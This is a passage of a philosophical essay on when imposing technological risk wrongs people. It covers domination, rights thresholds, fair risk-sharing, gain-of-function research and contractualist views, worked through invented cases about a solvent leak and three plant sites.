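Maheshwari and Nyholm think Ferretti counts the wrong kind of freedom. They draw on republican political theory, especially the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone else has arbitrary power over them. Power is arbitrary if those subject to it do not control it, so that its holder can use it at will and with impunity. An enslaved person with a kind master may be able to do almost anything, but only while the master permits it.

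Maheshwari and Nyholm start from two reported cases. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at Google's experimental self-driving cars and slashed their tyres. A mother whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit by one complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." In March 2020, cleaners at Amazon's offices in San Francisco complained that their contractors had sent them into rooms used by people with the coronavirus without telling them so, while office staff received full information and protection. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that in both cases one side could decide how safe the other would be, and the people at risk could neither contest the decision nor easily leave.

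Nora was in the same position. The company could decide whether to leak solvent and whether to tell her, and she had no way to hold it to account. She would have lacked this protection even if she had stayed well, and even in a year without a leak. The account therefore applies easily to risks that never materialise. But the loss it identifies is Nora's lack of security against the company's power, and the solvent in her well is only one use of that power.

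One worry is that the account condemns too much. A person playing frisbee in a park puts strangers at a slight risk without asking them, and every driver depends on the restraint of other drivers. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that domination is a reason against such activities, but that the benefits of the activities can outweigh it. Another worry is that the cleaners' employers already dominated them, and the infection risk merely revealed this. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination comes in degrees and covers different parts of life. An employer who controls a cleaner's hours gains further power over her by also controlling her exposure to disease.

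Nora's ignorance raises a harder problem. The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept some nuclear missiles in working order during the 1990s. Nobody else knew about them, and the general never meant to use them. Gaus thought it absurd to say that everyone within range became freer when the general gave them up.

*Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* defends the republican answer that people lose freedom when a general could launch missiles at them and no institution is checking on him, even if he never does. It argues that such cases help to find gaps in citizens' protections. This gives officials a good reason to inspect missiles and chemical plants, but it is less clear that a man who never heard of the general was less free because of him.

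Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that their account does not cover babies or animals, whom people can wrong in other ways. It also gives only a rough guide to how intense domination is, which depends on how important the threatened options are and how well others can check the power. If residents of sites A and B had equally little say, the account would miss most of the difference between a one-in-a-million risk and one 900 times as large.

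### The case for saying that Nora lost nothing

The simplest answer is that Nora lost nothing. On a standard account, an event harms a person if it leaves her with less well-being than she would otherwise have had, and the leak did not affect Nora's well-being. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry adds that her interest in avoiding the risk derives from her interest in staying healthy, and she stayed healthy. If she had heard about the leak and spent years worrying, she would have been harmed by the fear rather than by the exposure to risk itself.

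It is hard to accept that the company did nothing wrong to her just because the risk never materialised, since it would have behaved exactly the same way if she had died. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out, in discussing Oberdiek, that distress cannot explain the wrong either, because a wrongful risk is wrongful whether or not it upsets anyone.

Bowen avoids this conclusion by separating wrongs from harms. He agrees that a woman who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate does something morally significant, and argues only that its significance cannot lie in a harm to the housemate. This seems right, and it is less damaging to theories of fair distribution than it first appears. Even a losing lottery ticket is worth something before the draw, and someone can hand out the tickets unfairly. A regulator can likewise distribute chances of cancer unfairly, even though most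 of the people exposed will stay healthy. Ferretti's earlier proposal to treat risk as a burden of cooperation does not depend on every exposed person ending up worse off.

### What a regulator would measure

Most of these accounts need probabilities, and Nora's probability is less definite than "9 in 10,000" suggests. If it is a frequency, it depends on which group the analyst puts her in. She is a resident, a woman of a certain age and a person with certain genes, and the rate may differ among these groups. Placani and Broadhead note in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations* that this problem has no established solution. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, concluded that regulators have no normative basis for relying on frequencies and should stop doing so. If the number instead expresses what officials have reason to believe, it can guide their decision, but it describes their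 evidence as much as Nora's situation.

The accounts also support different regulatory remedies. The last column of the table lists changes that would count as improvements even if the expected number of cancers stayed the same.

| What matters | What the regulator measures | An improvement with the same expected cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted risk | Each person's probability of harm, and whether they would object to it | Moving the exposure to people who do not mind it |
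| Autonomy | Whether each person has enough good options that are safe | A second water supply, even for people who go on using the well |
| Overall freedom | Combinations of actions open to each person, weighted by probability | Any new options, including a footpath |
| Freedom from domination | Who decides about the exposure, and whether residents can find out, object and leave | A right for residents to inspect the plant and stop the leak |
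| Harm and fear only | Illness, death and distress | Keeping the leak secret from people who would worry |

The last row is a serious problem for a regulator who counts only harm and fear. If it was too late to do anything about the solvent, telling the residents would distress them without preventing any illness, so the regulator would have a reason to keep quiet. A welfarist can reply, as with the company that hid its risk figures, that people lose trust when they discover what was kept from them. But then Nora's claim to be told depends on whether she would have found out.

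## When is it fair to make people carry a share of technological risk?

If the company wronged Nora by letting solvent into her well, that may be because she had a right not to be put at risk. Such a right would give her a complaint even though she stayed healthy. But a driver who passes her house also exposes her to a small chance of death, and so does a neighbour who burns coal. Anyone who defends this right has to explain why the leak violates it but driving and burning coal do not.

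### How small a risk still violates a right?

The philosopher Robert Nozick, who defended strong individual rights, asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a probability of harm can be and still violate the rights of the person exposed to it. If any probability is enough, almost every action is forbidden, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Smith points out in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that even making toast carries a chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Asking for permission does not solve the problem, because everyone would then have a veto, as Sven Ove Hansson (2004) notes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. Nora could forbid her neighbours to drive, and they could forbid her to heat her house with coal.

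According to a Stockholm University project, the paralysis comes from assuming that nobody may ever infringe a right and that a right against a risk is as strong as the right against the harm itself. Rights theorists have tried giving up each assumption.

Those who give up the assumption of equal strength hold that people have a right only against risks above some threshold, say a 1 in 500,000 chance of death. This would permit making toast and forbid ordinary Russian roulette, but it is unclear what justifies this number. Hansson repeats Nozick's objection that under traditional rights theories, stealing a pin violates a right, however little the pin is worth. Since these theories set no minimum for harm, there is no obvious basis for adding one for probability.

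Nozick also considered a limit on expected harm, the probability multiplied by the severity. If death is a thousand times as bad as a broken arm, a limit that allows a 1 in 500,000 chance of death also allows a 1 in 500 chance of a broken arm. The permitted probability then depends on the severity of the harm, but someone still has to choose the limit.

Smith describes two cases that pose a problem for any threshold. In the first, a man puts a bullet into one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping stranger. The chance of death is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, yet a bystander could surely use force to stop him. In the second, which Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a chemical in either a pond or a river. Using the pond gives his neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, while using the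 river gives each of a million people downstream a 1 in a million chance. The threshold rules out the pond and allows the river. But if the risks downstream are independent, dumping the chemical in the river has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person.

The river resembles site A. A regulator who relied only on the threshold would not object to the plant at A, however many people lived there. If a hundred million people lived there, the plant would kill about a hundred of them a year without violating anyone's right.

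### Paying for the risk

In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy gives up the other assumption. According to Smith, he holds that every risk imposition infringes a right, but that strong enough reasons can justify the infringement. For example, a dying man may take medicine from someone else's stock if he has no time to ask. On this view, dumping the chemical in the river infringes a million rights and dumping it in the pond infringes one, so dumping it in the river is worse.

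Smith objects that this makes rights too weak, since a wish for toast would be enough to override one. It also does not explain the difference between making toast and the 100,000 revolvers. McCarthy answers that the gunman intends to impose the risk. Smith then imagines a man with a broken toaster who plays the revolver game only because someone has promised him toast for it. This man has no interest in endangering anyone, yet his action seems hardly better. Smith concludes that we should consider normalcy as well as probability. It is normal for a gun to fire when the loaded chamber comes up, but not for a toaster to burn down a house.

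A defender of McCarthy's view can add that people who infringe a right owe compensation, which would show that the right still matters. But if they owe it to everyone they put at risk, even trivial risks create debts. At $10 million per statistical life, a one-in-ten-billion risk of death is worth a tenth of a cent. A driver who imposed that risk on each of 2,000 people would have to find them all and give each of them a tenth of a cent, and this requirement would stop people driving about as effectively as a ban. If drivers owe compensation only to the people they injure, the debts are manageable, but nobody owes Nora anything, and compensation can't help the people who are killed.

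The philosopher Sune Holm argues that neither the threshold nor the duty to compensate is enough to defend a right against risk. He compares compensating people only when harm follows to paying for a lottery ticket only if it wins. Compensating them for the risk itself brings the paralysis back. In his view, the problem looks fatal unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

Nozick also worried that if a society permits assaults provided the attacker pays compensation afterwards, everyone has to live in fear of them, and nobody compensates the people who were afraid but never attacked. A very small risk may frighten no one by itself, but many such risks together can. Nozick thought a society might therefore permit mining and trains because they are valuable enough, while forbidding compulsory Russian roulette that was no more dangerous to a passer-by. He admitted that this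 requires an institution entitled to decide which activities are worth their risks, and a society without a government has no such institution.

Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, is more hopeful about a theory based on rights. He points out that the driver has rights too. Everyone has a right not to face a relevant risk without sufficient reason, but also a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. He treats a risk as a risk to freedom, and permits it, if a general ban would restrict people's freedom too much. He requires a sufficient reason when a general permission would endanger people's well-being too much. This avoids the absurd conclusion about toast. It helps less with a chemical plant, because a company can't claim that it needs the plant to lead its own life, and the "sufficient reason" will usually be a benefit to other people. A regulator must then decide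 whether that benefit justifies the danger to the residents.

### Risk as a burden of cooperation

So far the argument has been about what one person may do to another. Ferretti (2010), in *Risk and Distributive Justice*, asks how regulators can equitably distribute the risks for which people increasingly hold governments responsible, especially those of new technologies and biotechnology. She proposes to treat risk as a burden of cooperation. Cai (2022), in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, similarly holds society responsible for many common risks because they are by-products of the institutions it has chosen. For example, a driver may endanger a pedestrian, but a government built the road, set the speed limit and licensed the car.

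A well-known source for the idea that citizens share burdens is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which Ferretti cites. Rawls described society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. People do better by cooperating than they would alone, but each wants a larger share of the benefits and a smaller share of the burdens. Principles of justice determine how institutions should divide both.

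Ferretti's proposal can be reconstructed in these terms. Nearly everyone takes part in the arrangement that provides electricity, medicines and food, and it cannot work without some danger. The residents of site B have no greater duty to bear this danger than anyone else who uses the electricity. The institutions that run the arrangement must therefore divide its dangers fairly, just as they must divide taxes fairly. A tax office does not need to know how unhappy each bill makes the person who pays it. Similarly, a regulator could compare people's shares of risk by the size of the burden, without first estimating their well-being. Ferretti later measured this burden as a loss of overall freedom.

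On this reading, the government owes the residents something before anyone falls ill. That differs from the old tort law rule Ferretti mentions, "he who breaks must pay". It also differs from the compensation scheme Holm criticises, because drivers don't have to compensate each passer-by. A government can tax fuel and spend the revenue on crossings and hospitals.

Ferretti notes that sharing risks differs from sharing opportunities because people can ignore an opportunity but cannot decline a risk imposed on them. People harmed by an equally shared risk may therefore have had no choice, unlike those who end up worse off because they chose not to use equal opportunities. She also refers to "luck egalitarians", who, like Dworkin, separate the results of choice from bad luck. In health care, Dworkin's approach would give everyone basic insurance and let people buy more privately. A regulator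 could likewise guarantee everyone basic protection from industrial hazards and leave mountaineers to insure themselves.

One objection is that nobody asked the residents of B whether they wanted to join. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart held that people who benefit from others' restraint in a common enterprise should accept the same restraint, an idea known as the principle of fairness. Critics reply that giving people things they never requested doesn't create an obligation. This is convincing for a book, which the recipient can send back, but less convincing for roads, power lines and public health, which people can't practically refuse and which even the objectors rely on. But the terms need to be better when people have less choice about joining.

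### Hansson's rule and the driver

Hansson starts from the premise that each person has a prima facie right not to have their health or property put at risk by others. This means the right holds unless something overrides it. He tries one rule after another to find the conditions that do.

A greater benefit to just anyone can't override the right not to be put at risk, because a company could then endanger Nora to enrich its shareholders. But if only a greater benefit to Nora could override it, she could stop every driver whose trips do her no good. So Hansson allows people to expose one another to the same risk when each gains from the arrangement, as drivers do. This is still too strict because it covers only exchanges of the same risk. Nora may live near a factory that makes paint she never buys, while its customers live near a factory that makes her medicines. To permit both factories,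 the rule has to let different risks and benefits offset each other across a social system.

Such a system can still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which the lower class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society, while the upper class lives in safety. Everyone gains, so the rule would permit it. He therefore adds a requirement of justice. Others may expose a person to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". This gives three conditions:

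- The risk belongs to a social system for risk-taking.
- The person exposed to the risk is better off with the system.
- She receives a fair share of its advantages.

Motor traffic is a system with common rules and licences. It puts an eighty-year-old man who has never driven at risk whenever he crosses the street, but it also brings him food, visitors and, if necessary, an ambulance. He probably gains on balance. Whether he gets a fair share depends on details that an argument about driving in general would miss. If the city has built its main road through his district, where few people own cars, he and his neighbours bear much of the danger and pollution of other people's trips. Under Hansson's rule, the city could keep its traffic but would have to move the road, slow the cars or give the district something in return.

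Hansson adds that the system overrides the man's right but does not cancel it, so a driver who is allowed to put him at risk can still owe him something, such as care at the crossing.

Hansson's rule also changes what a regulator has to prove. The regulator must explain why it is acceptable for each exposed person to face the risk, whereas ordinary risk analysis only requires showing that total benefits exceed total risks. A welfarist may object that this could block very useful projects for the sake of a few people who gain nothing from them. But if a project's benefits are large, its owners can usually afford to give the people at risk a share. Cost-benefit analysts ask only whether the winners could compensate the losers, whereas Hansson's rule would often require the winners to actually compensate them.

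### A laboratory that puts everyone at risk

Gain-of-function research is a harder case. Scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent, usually to learn how a pandemic might arise and how to prepare for it. In 2012 journals published work on strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread between ferrets through the air. Critics warned that such strains could escape by accident or be made into weapons that might kill millions or even billions of people. In 2014 the American government paused funding for such experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The National Institutes of Health commissioned an ethical analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid 2016).

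Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of releasing a virus that would kill one person in a thousand worldwide. Each person's risk of dying from it is 1 in 10 million per year, a tenth of the risk at site A, but with eight billion people the expected deaths are 800 per year. Suppose also that the research leads to better vaccines, available to half of humanity, which lower each recipient's yearly risk of dying in a natural pandemic by 3 in 10 million. All these figures are invented.

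The vaccines save 1,200 lives a year on average, so the research saves 400 on balance, and a regulator who minimises expected deaths approves it. The threshold of 1 in 500,000 would also permit it. Hansson's rule would not, because people who can get the vaccines lower their risk by 2 in 10 million overall, while the other half of humanity takes on an extra risk of 1 in 10 million and gets nothing for it. If the funders could guarantee the vaccines to everyone, each person would gain and the research would save 1,600 lives a year on balance.

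Selgelid addresses the same concern under the heading of justice. A study is less acceptable to the extent that its risks fall on some people more than others or on people who are unlikely to benefit, or that the people it harms are not compensated. Justice is only one of eight considerations. The others are the importance of the research question, the balance of benefits and risks, efforts to reduce the risks, efforts to make them manageable, democratic decision-making, the quality of the evidence and acceptance by other countries. Studies can do better or worse on each, and the framework sets no fixed threshold for acceptability. A very important study could therefore be reasonably acceptable despite an uneven distribution of risk, whereas under Hansson's rule a study that fails the condition of fairness is impermissible.

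Selgelid's approach seems more realistic for a funding committee that has to compare imperfect proposals, but it gives less protection to people without access to the vaccines, because a committee can always decide that the research question was important enough. The safety measures may also be unfair. Some scientists object that requiring laboratories of the highest containment level would exclude researchers in poorer countries from the work. If those countries bear the risk anyway, excluding their researchers leaves them with even less of the benefit.

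### Which system, and better off than what?

A defender of the laboratory could answer that people without the new vaccines still gain from medical research as a whole. This points to a weakness in Hansson's rule, because once different risks and benefits can offset each other, it is hard to say what belongs to the system. The plant at site B by itself gives its residents some jobs and electricity in return for a high risk of death. But if the system is the whole industrial economy, which has also given them hospitals and clean water, almost any plant would pass.

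The best reply is that anyone who counts the wider system's benefits must also count its burdens. The plant may be fair if other towns accept comparable dangers for B's benefit, but if B's residents already live beside a motorway and a landfill, it adds to a share of risk that was already too large. This works in principle, but an agency that licenses chemical plants may know little about roads and landfills, and may have no power to reduce those risks in exchange.

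The baseline for judging whether people benefit matters as much as the width of the system. Even Hansson's lower class is better off than it would be outside society, so that baseline excludes very little. If the baseline is life before the plant, the residents of B may well be worse off. The most demanding baseline is the best available alternative for each person, but no site could meet it, because the residents of B would prefer the plant at A and each inhabitant of A would prefer it at B. The comparison therefore has to be with an alternative that is itself fair to everyone, so the result depends mostly on what counts as fair.

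Hansson calls the rule a preliminary proposal that needs specifying, and fairness can mean several things. In a hypothetical example, there are three ways of organising dangerous work and two groups of equal size. The figures show how much better off each person is than they would be outside society.

| System | Workers in dangerous jobs | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 1 | 100 |
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 |
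| Safer work and higher pay | 30 | 60 |

Both groups gain under all three systems. Someone who wants the largest total picks the two-class society. A strict egalitarian picks equal shares, although everyone would do better under the third system, with its safer work and higher pay. Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible, so it supports the third system if the figures measure the social goods he cared about. If they measure well-being, a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of the figures also picks the third system. In cases like this, welfarists and non-welfarists may support the same safer workplaces for different reasons.

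They are more likely to differ when every option puts someone in serious danger. In an example from Hansson, a chemical factory has a gas leak. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Hansson thinks a rational manager may refuse to sacrifice the repairman, although releasing the gas means ten expected deaths. But the neighbours also have a right not to be put at risk, and his rule does not tell the manager how to weigh their rights against the repairman's. Its defenders could say that the factory should have trained more staff and fitted remote valves, so that nobody faced this choice. That is good advice for designing a system, but it does not help the manager choose once the gas is leaking.

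### People outside the scheme

A scheme can also endanger people who take no part in it. Suppose a country builds a power plant on its border, and the wind carries the emissions to villages on the other side that get no electricity or jobs from it. Under Hansson's rule, the system does not benefit the villagers, so they keep their right and the country may not expose them to the emissions. On the reconstruction of Ferretti's view, they have no duty to bear the burdens of an arrangement in which they do not cooperate. Both conclusions are plausible, but if applied strictly, they would forbid any smoke from crossing a border, and the problem of paralysis would arise again between countries.

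Governments can partly avoid this by making the scheme larger. A treaty could give the villages cheap electricity and a say over the emissions, or both countries could accept similar pollution from each other. Selgelid's demand for international engagement has a similar purpose, since a virus that escapes in one country can kill people in every country. Extending the scheme across borders goes beyond Rawls's original theory, which he designed for a single society that he treated as closed. A treaty needs a partner that can bargain, and villagers whose own government ignores them may get nothing from it.

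The idea of cooperation is least helpful with people who cannot contribute. If only those who contribute have a claim to fair shares, a severely disabled resident of site B has none, and neither do people not yet born, who can do nothing for us. Ferretti includes future generations among the groups across which regulators should distribute risk, so she needs a wider idea of who belongs to the scheme. Hansson's right has an advantage here because people have it whether or not they contribute.

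## Must a risk be justifiable to each person exposed to it?

People who contribute nothing to a common scheme can still ask why others may endanger them. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a contractualist theory of right and wrong, which permits an act only if it is allowed by some principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Under this theory, a severely disabled resident of site B has as much standing to reject a principle as the plant's best customer.

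Under contractualism, people may reject a principle only for personal reasons, such as its effect on their own lives, and not because it would lower total well-being. Contractualists therefore compare complaints one at a time and choose the option against which the strongest individual complaint is weakest. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. A utilitarian would let Ann die if that spared enough people a headache. A contractualist would save her regardless of their number, because none of them has a complaint nearly as strong as hers and no one suffers all the headaches combined.

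Requiring justification to each person works well when we know what will happen to whom. Regulators seldom know that, and contractualists disagree about how strong a person's complaint is when they face only a chance of harm.

### A vaccine for a million children

Suppose a disease will leave each of a million children deaf in one ear unless they get a vaccine. But the vaccine gives each child an independent 1 in 1,000,000 chance of dying. Life with one deaf ear rates 95 on a scale from 0 for death to 100 for full health. The figures are invented.

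Ex ante contractualists discount a possible harm by its probability. Each child's expected well-being is 99.9999 with the vaccine and 95 without it, so no child has a complaint against the programme. If the health authority cancelled it, every child would have a complaint of almost 5 units.

Ex post contractualists judge a risk by the losses of whoever ends up harmed. The programme has a 63% chance of killing at least one child, the same chance of a death as in a year at site A. That child would lose 95 units, while a child who went deaf in one ear would lose 5. Since ex post contractualists don't add up the smaller losses, they apparently have to cancel the programme and let a million children lose hearing in one ear to avoid one likely death. The same reasoning counts against air travel and most large building projects.

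Scanlon replied in 1998 that we should compare general principles. A principle that forbade all behaviour that might kill someone would be far too confining, so people can reasonably reject it in favour of one that requires reasonable precautions. The authority would have to test the vaccine and watch for allergies, but could then use it. This reply is convincing for vaccination in general, because a ban on all vaccines would also kill children, but less so for this vaccine, since nobody would die without it.

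Another reply is to discount the victim's complaint by the chance that there will be a victim. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, gives the example of a flight path over a small island, where a plane might crash and kill an inhabitant. The discount allows the flights to go ahead, whereas without it this remote possibility would outweigh every passenger's interest in flying.

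But the vaccination programme is still ruled out after the discount, because the discounted complaint is 63% of 95, or about 60, which is far more than 5. The discount also makes the verdict depend on the size of the programme. For 10,000 children, the chance of a death is only 1% and the discounted complaint is just under 1 unit, so the authority may vaccinate them. The limit is around 54,000 children. An authority could apparently vaccinate the whole million by running a hundred separate programmes, although this would change nothing for any child.

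*The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) maintains that the ex post view is still viable, but that it must answer the objection that it seems to ban valuable activities. Scanlon has since changed his position and, according to Rüger, credits an earlier version of a paper by the philosopher Johann Frick for the change.

### What one can say to each child

That paper, *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defends the ex ante view. In Frick's case, as Rüger sets it out, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

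- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but each will have a paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of no protection, so about 1,000 will die.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and is certain to fail for the other 1,000, whom the doctors can already name because of a genetic peculiarity.

Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. He asks what we would choose for one child, Ann, if we cared only about her. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg 8, Vaccine 1 gives her 8 and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 9.99, so we would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child. If the doctors use Vaccine 2, they can tell each family, whatever happens, that they did what was best for their child on the evidence they had. They could not say this to the families of the 1,000 children whom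 Vaccine 3 would certainly fail. An ex post contractualist would choose Vaccine 1 over both the others and see little difference between Vaccines 2 and 3, because children die under both.

Rüger calls Frick's argument very seductive but rejects it. He imagines that the doctors test all the children for the genetic peculiarity and then lose the names in a computer failure. Vaccine 3 now gives each child the same 99.9% chance as Vaccine 2, so Frick has to permit it. If the doctors recovered the names, Frick would have to forbid it again, although the vaccine would fail the same children in both cases. Frick accepts a similar conclusion himself. He thinks that if only a very expensive test could identify the doomed children, doctors may use the vaccine without testing.

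Regulators also choose how much to find out about a risk. At site A, a study of the wind might show that a tenth of the population bears all the risk, which would make the strongest ex ante complaint ten times as strong. So an authority that wants to build the plant has a reason not to commission the study. Ex ante contractualists can answer that people may reject a principle that lets officials avoid cheap and useful information, but they still have to say how expensive a study must be before officials may skip it.

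In Rüger's other example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. He lets a bystander choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box or at the 25 heavy ones. If he shoots at the ordinary box, the person inside will die. If he shoots at the heavy ones, splinters will disfigure the people inside, and each person's well-being will fall from 10 to 9.5. When the bystander can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, both kinds of contractualist save her, because she would lose 10 and nobody else would lose more than 0.5.

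Now suppose the boxes are opaque and the hostages don't know who is in the ordinary one. Each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. An ex ante contractualist would therefore let the villain kill the person in the ordinary box. Rüger sees no reason why painting the boxes should make it acceptable to let someone be killed. An ex ante contractualist can reply that the hostages, if they cared about their expected well-being, would all have asked for this choice, and that the bystander would have to override all of them to save a person none of them could identify.

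### Is this cost-benefit analysis under another name?

The hostages have this preference because twenty-five losses of 0.5 add up to 12.5, more than the 10 that one person would lose by dying. When everyone faces the same chances, each person's expected well-being is the expected total divided by the number of people. In that case, the option with the best prospects for each person also has the highest expected total, so contractualists who start from individual complaints arrive at the aggregation they wanted to avoid.

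The legal scholar Barbara Fried makes this kind of objection, pointing out that almost no conduct is certain beforehand to harm anyone, since even a gun held to someone's head may misfire. If contractualists can refuse to aggregate only when harm is certain, they have little to say about real decisions. Keating's *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* quotes her claim that cost-benefit analysis is "the only game in town" for setting standards for useful but risky acts.

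The charge is fair in the vaccine case, but the two methods give different answers when risks are unequal. In Lenman's case, a regulator chooses between an equal policy with 20 expected deaths and an unequal one with 11. Lenman also judges risks ex ante. On that view, each of the million people at higher risk under the unequal policy has a complaint almost ten times as strong as anyone's complaint against the equal policy, so the regulator should choose the equal policy despite the extra expected deaths.

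The methods can also give different results in a way that contractualists will like less. The $4 million filter at site A would reduce each inhabitant's yearly risk by 1 in 2 million, a benefit worth $5 at $10 million per statistical life. If the inhabitants share the cost equally, each pays $4, and the filter is justified under both methods. But if 4,000 shareholders pay, each loses $1,000 a year. Cost-benefit analysts still approve the filter, since the totals have not changed. A contractualist who compares complaints one by one rejects it, because each shareholder's loss is much larger than the $5 benefit to each inhabitant.

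A contractualist can avoid this conclusion by denying that all losses count alike. Keating argues that avoiding serious physical harm takes priority over providing benefits. Death and disability take away powers that people need whatever their aims are, while the value of most benefits depends on what a person wants. He bases this priority on autonomy, not well-being, and thinks only some benefits are important enough to justify a significant risk of devastating injury. A shareholder's dividend probably would not justify such a risk.

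American law already contains standards of this sort. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires regulators to limit pesticide residues on food to a level at which they are reasonably certain that no harm will follow, whatever that costs. Other statutes require companies to reduce significant risks as far as they can without endangering the long-term viability of the activity. If the filter at site B cost $8 million a year and its benefit was $4.5 million, it would fail a cost-benefit test, but this feasibility standard would require it as long as the plant could stay in business.

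The welfarist's best answer is that the same $8 million might prevent more deaths elsewhere. Giving priority to avoiding harm doesn't by itself favour the residents of B over people whom better roads or hospitals would save. But the company is unlikely to spend its savings that way, and the residents can reasonably ask why a use of the money that nobody intends should count against protecting them.

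### Risks that no one person creates

Keating's priority applies most naturally when a particular company creates a significant risk, but many risks don't come from any single company or person. Suppose people in a country of 10 million make 10 billion car journeys a year, and each journey has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone. No driver endangers anyone much, and each can easily justify a single journey, but together they kill about 100 people a year. Over an eighty-year life, each inhabitant has a 1 in 1,250 chance of being killed this way.

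The philosopher Aaron James argued in *The Distinctive Significance of Systemic Risk* (2017) that such risks raise a distinct moral question. A review in Jotwell cites a remark made some 120 years earlier by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. He said that the law of injuries had grown up around isolated wrongs such as assault and slander, but that the courts of his day mostly dealt with the effects of railways and factories. If we judge each journey separately, nobody seems to have to justify the hundred deaths.

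According to *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017), people who have good reason to take part in such activities share responsibility for ensuring that the risks are well regulated and fairly distributed. The article reports James's view that fairness requires taking reasonably available precautions that give each person at risk a favourable balance of expected benefits. In the example, the inhabitants would have a claim to crossings and speed limits even if every driver had been careful.

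A regulator's count of expected deaths already includes the hundred deaths, but James's argument adds a claim about who owes a justification and to whom. That claim would still apply if better roads cost more than the lives they saved were worth in a cost-benefit analysis. The argument also rules out averaging risk over the whole country. Frick could break his vaccination case into a million identical gambles, but *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that the routine activities it examines do not divide up in this way. A pedestrian beside a main road faces more danger than a commuter in a large car, and the authorities have to justify the traffic to each of them.

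### What contractualists say about the three sites

For sites A, B and C, we can measure the strongest complaint in a year as a fraction of a complaint against certain death. The ex post figures multiply the complaint against certain death by the chance that anyone will die.

| Site | Strongest ex ante complaint | Strongest ex post complaint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000001 | about 0.63 |
| B | 0.0009 | about 0.59 |
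| C | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

An ex ante contractualist rules out B, because each of its residents could object to facing 900 times the risk that anyone would face elsewhere. The contractualist has no preference between A and C, where everyone has the same prospect.

The ex post result is odder. A and B rank nearly equal because a death is practically certain at both over forty years, so concentrating the risk on a thousand poor people makes almost no difference. C ranks far higher because there is very probably no victim in any year. An ex post contractualist who refuses to aggregate must count the possible death of a million people as no worse a complaint than the equally probable death of one. Fleurbaey's criterion also favoured C, but because it penalised unequal outcomes.

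### A small chance of mass death

The ranking of C points to a general difficulty with disasters. Curran describes a philanthropist, Arthur, who can fund either medical treatment or AI safety research. The treatment would go to ten patients who will certainly die without it and almost certainly live with it. The research would benefit a country of 100 million people by halving their one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes. This would save fifty lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment.

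Ex ante, each patient has a complaint about two million times as strong as that of anyone in the country, so a contractualist who compares complaints one by one has to fund the treatment.

Ex post contractualists usually favour prevention more than ex ante contractualists do. In Curran's example, five doses of a medicine can either cure one dying man or vaccinate five people, exactly one of whom will otherwise get the same fatal disease. Ex ante, the sick man's complaint is five times as strong as anyone else's. Ex post, the two options are equal, since one person will die either way. If the 100 million people in Arthur's case ran independent risks, Arthur could expect the research to prevent about fifty deaths, and the ex post view would favour it.

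But a catastrophe would kill them together, so there is no likely outcome in which fifty people die for lack of research. The research will almost certainly make no difference, but it has a five-in-ten-million chance of saving 100 million people. Arthur must therefore discount each of those people's complaints against death almost to nothing, and the ten patients' complaints again prevail.

Some contractualists allow limited aggregation. They might save ten people from quadriplegia instead of one from death, because the lesser harm is serious enough to be relevant to the greater one. Curran argues that a tiny risk of death isn't relevant to near-certain death. In her example, Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. Crossing would expose him to a very small risk of being killed, but most people would think it wrong of him not to cross. If Harry can't refuse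 to bear such a risk for the child's sake, the 100 million can't cite their own small risks as a reason to deny treatment to the ten who need it.

This moves too quickly from one person's duty to an official's choice. Suppose 100 million people each had to cross such a road to save the ten, with an independent five-in-ten-million chance of dying on the way. An official who sent them all would expect fifty deaths. Perhaps each of them should be willing to go, and yet nobody should send them. Curran can reply that this shows a problem only when the risks are independent. In Arthur's case, almost certainly nobody dies for lack of research.

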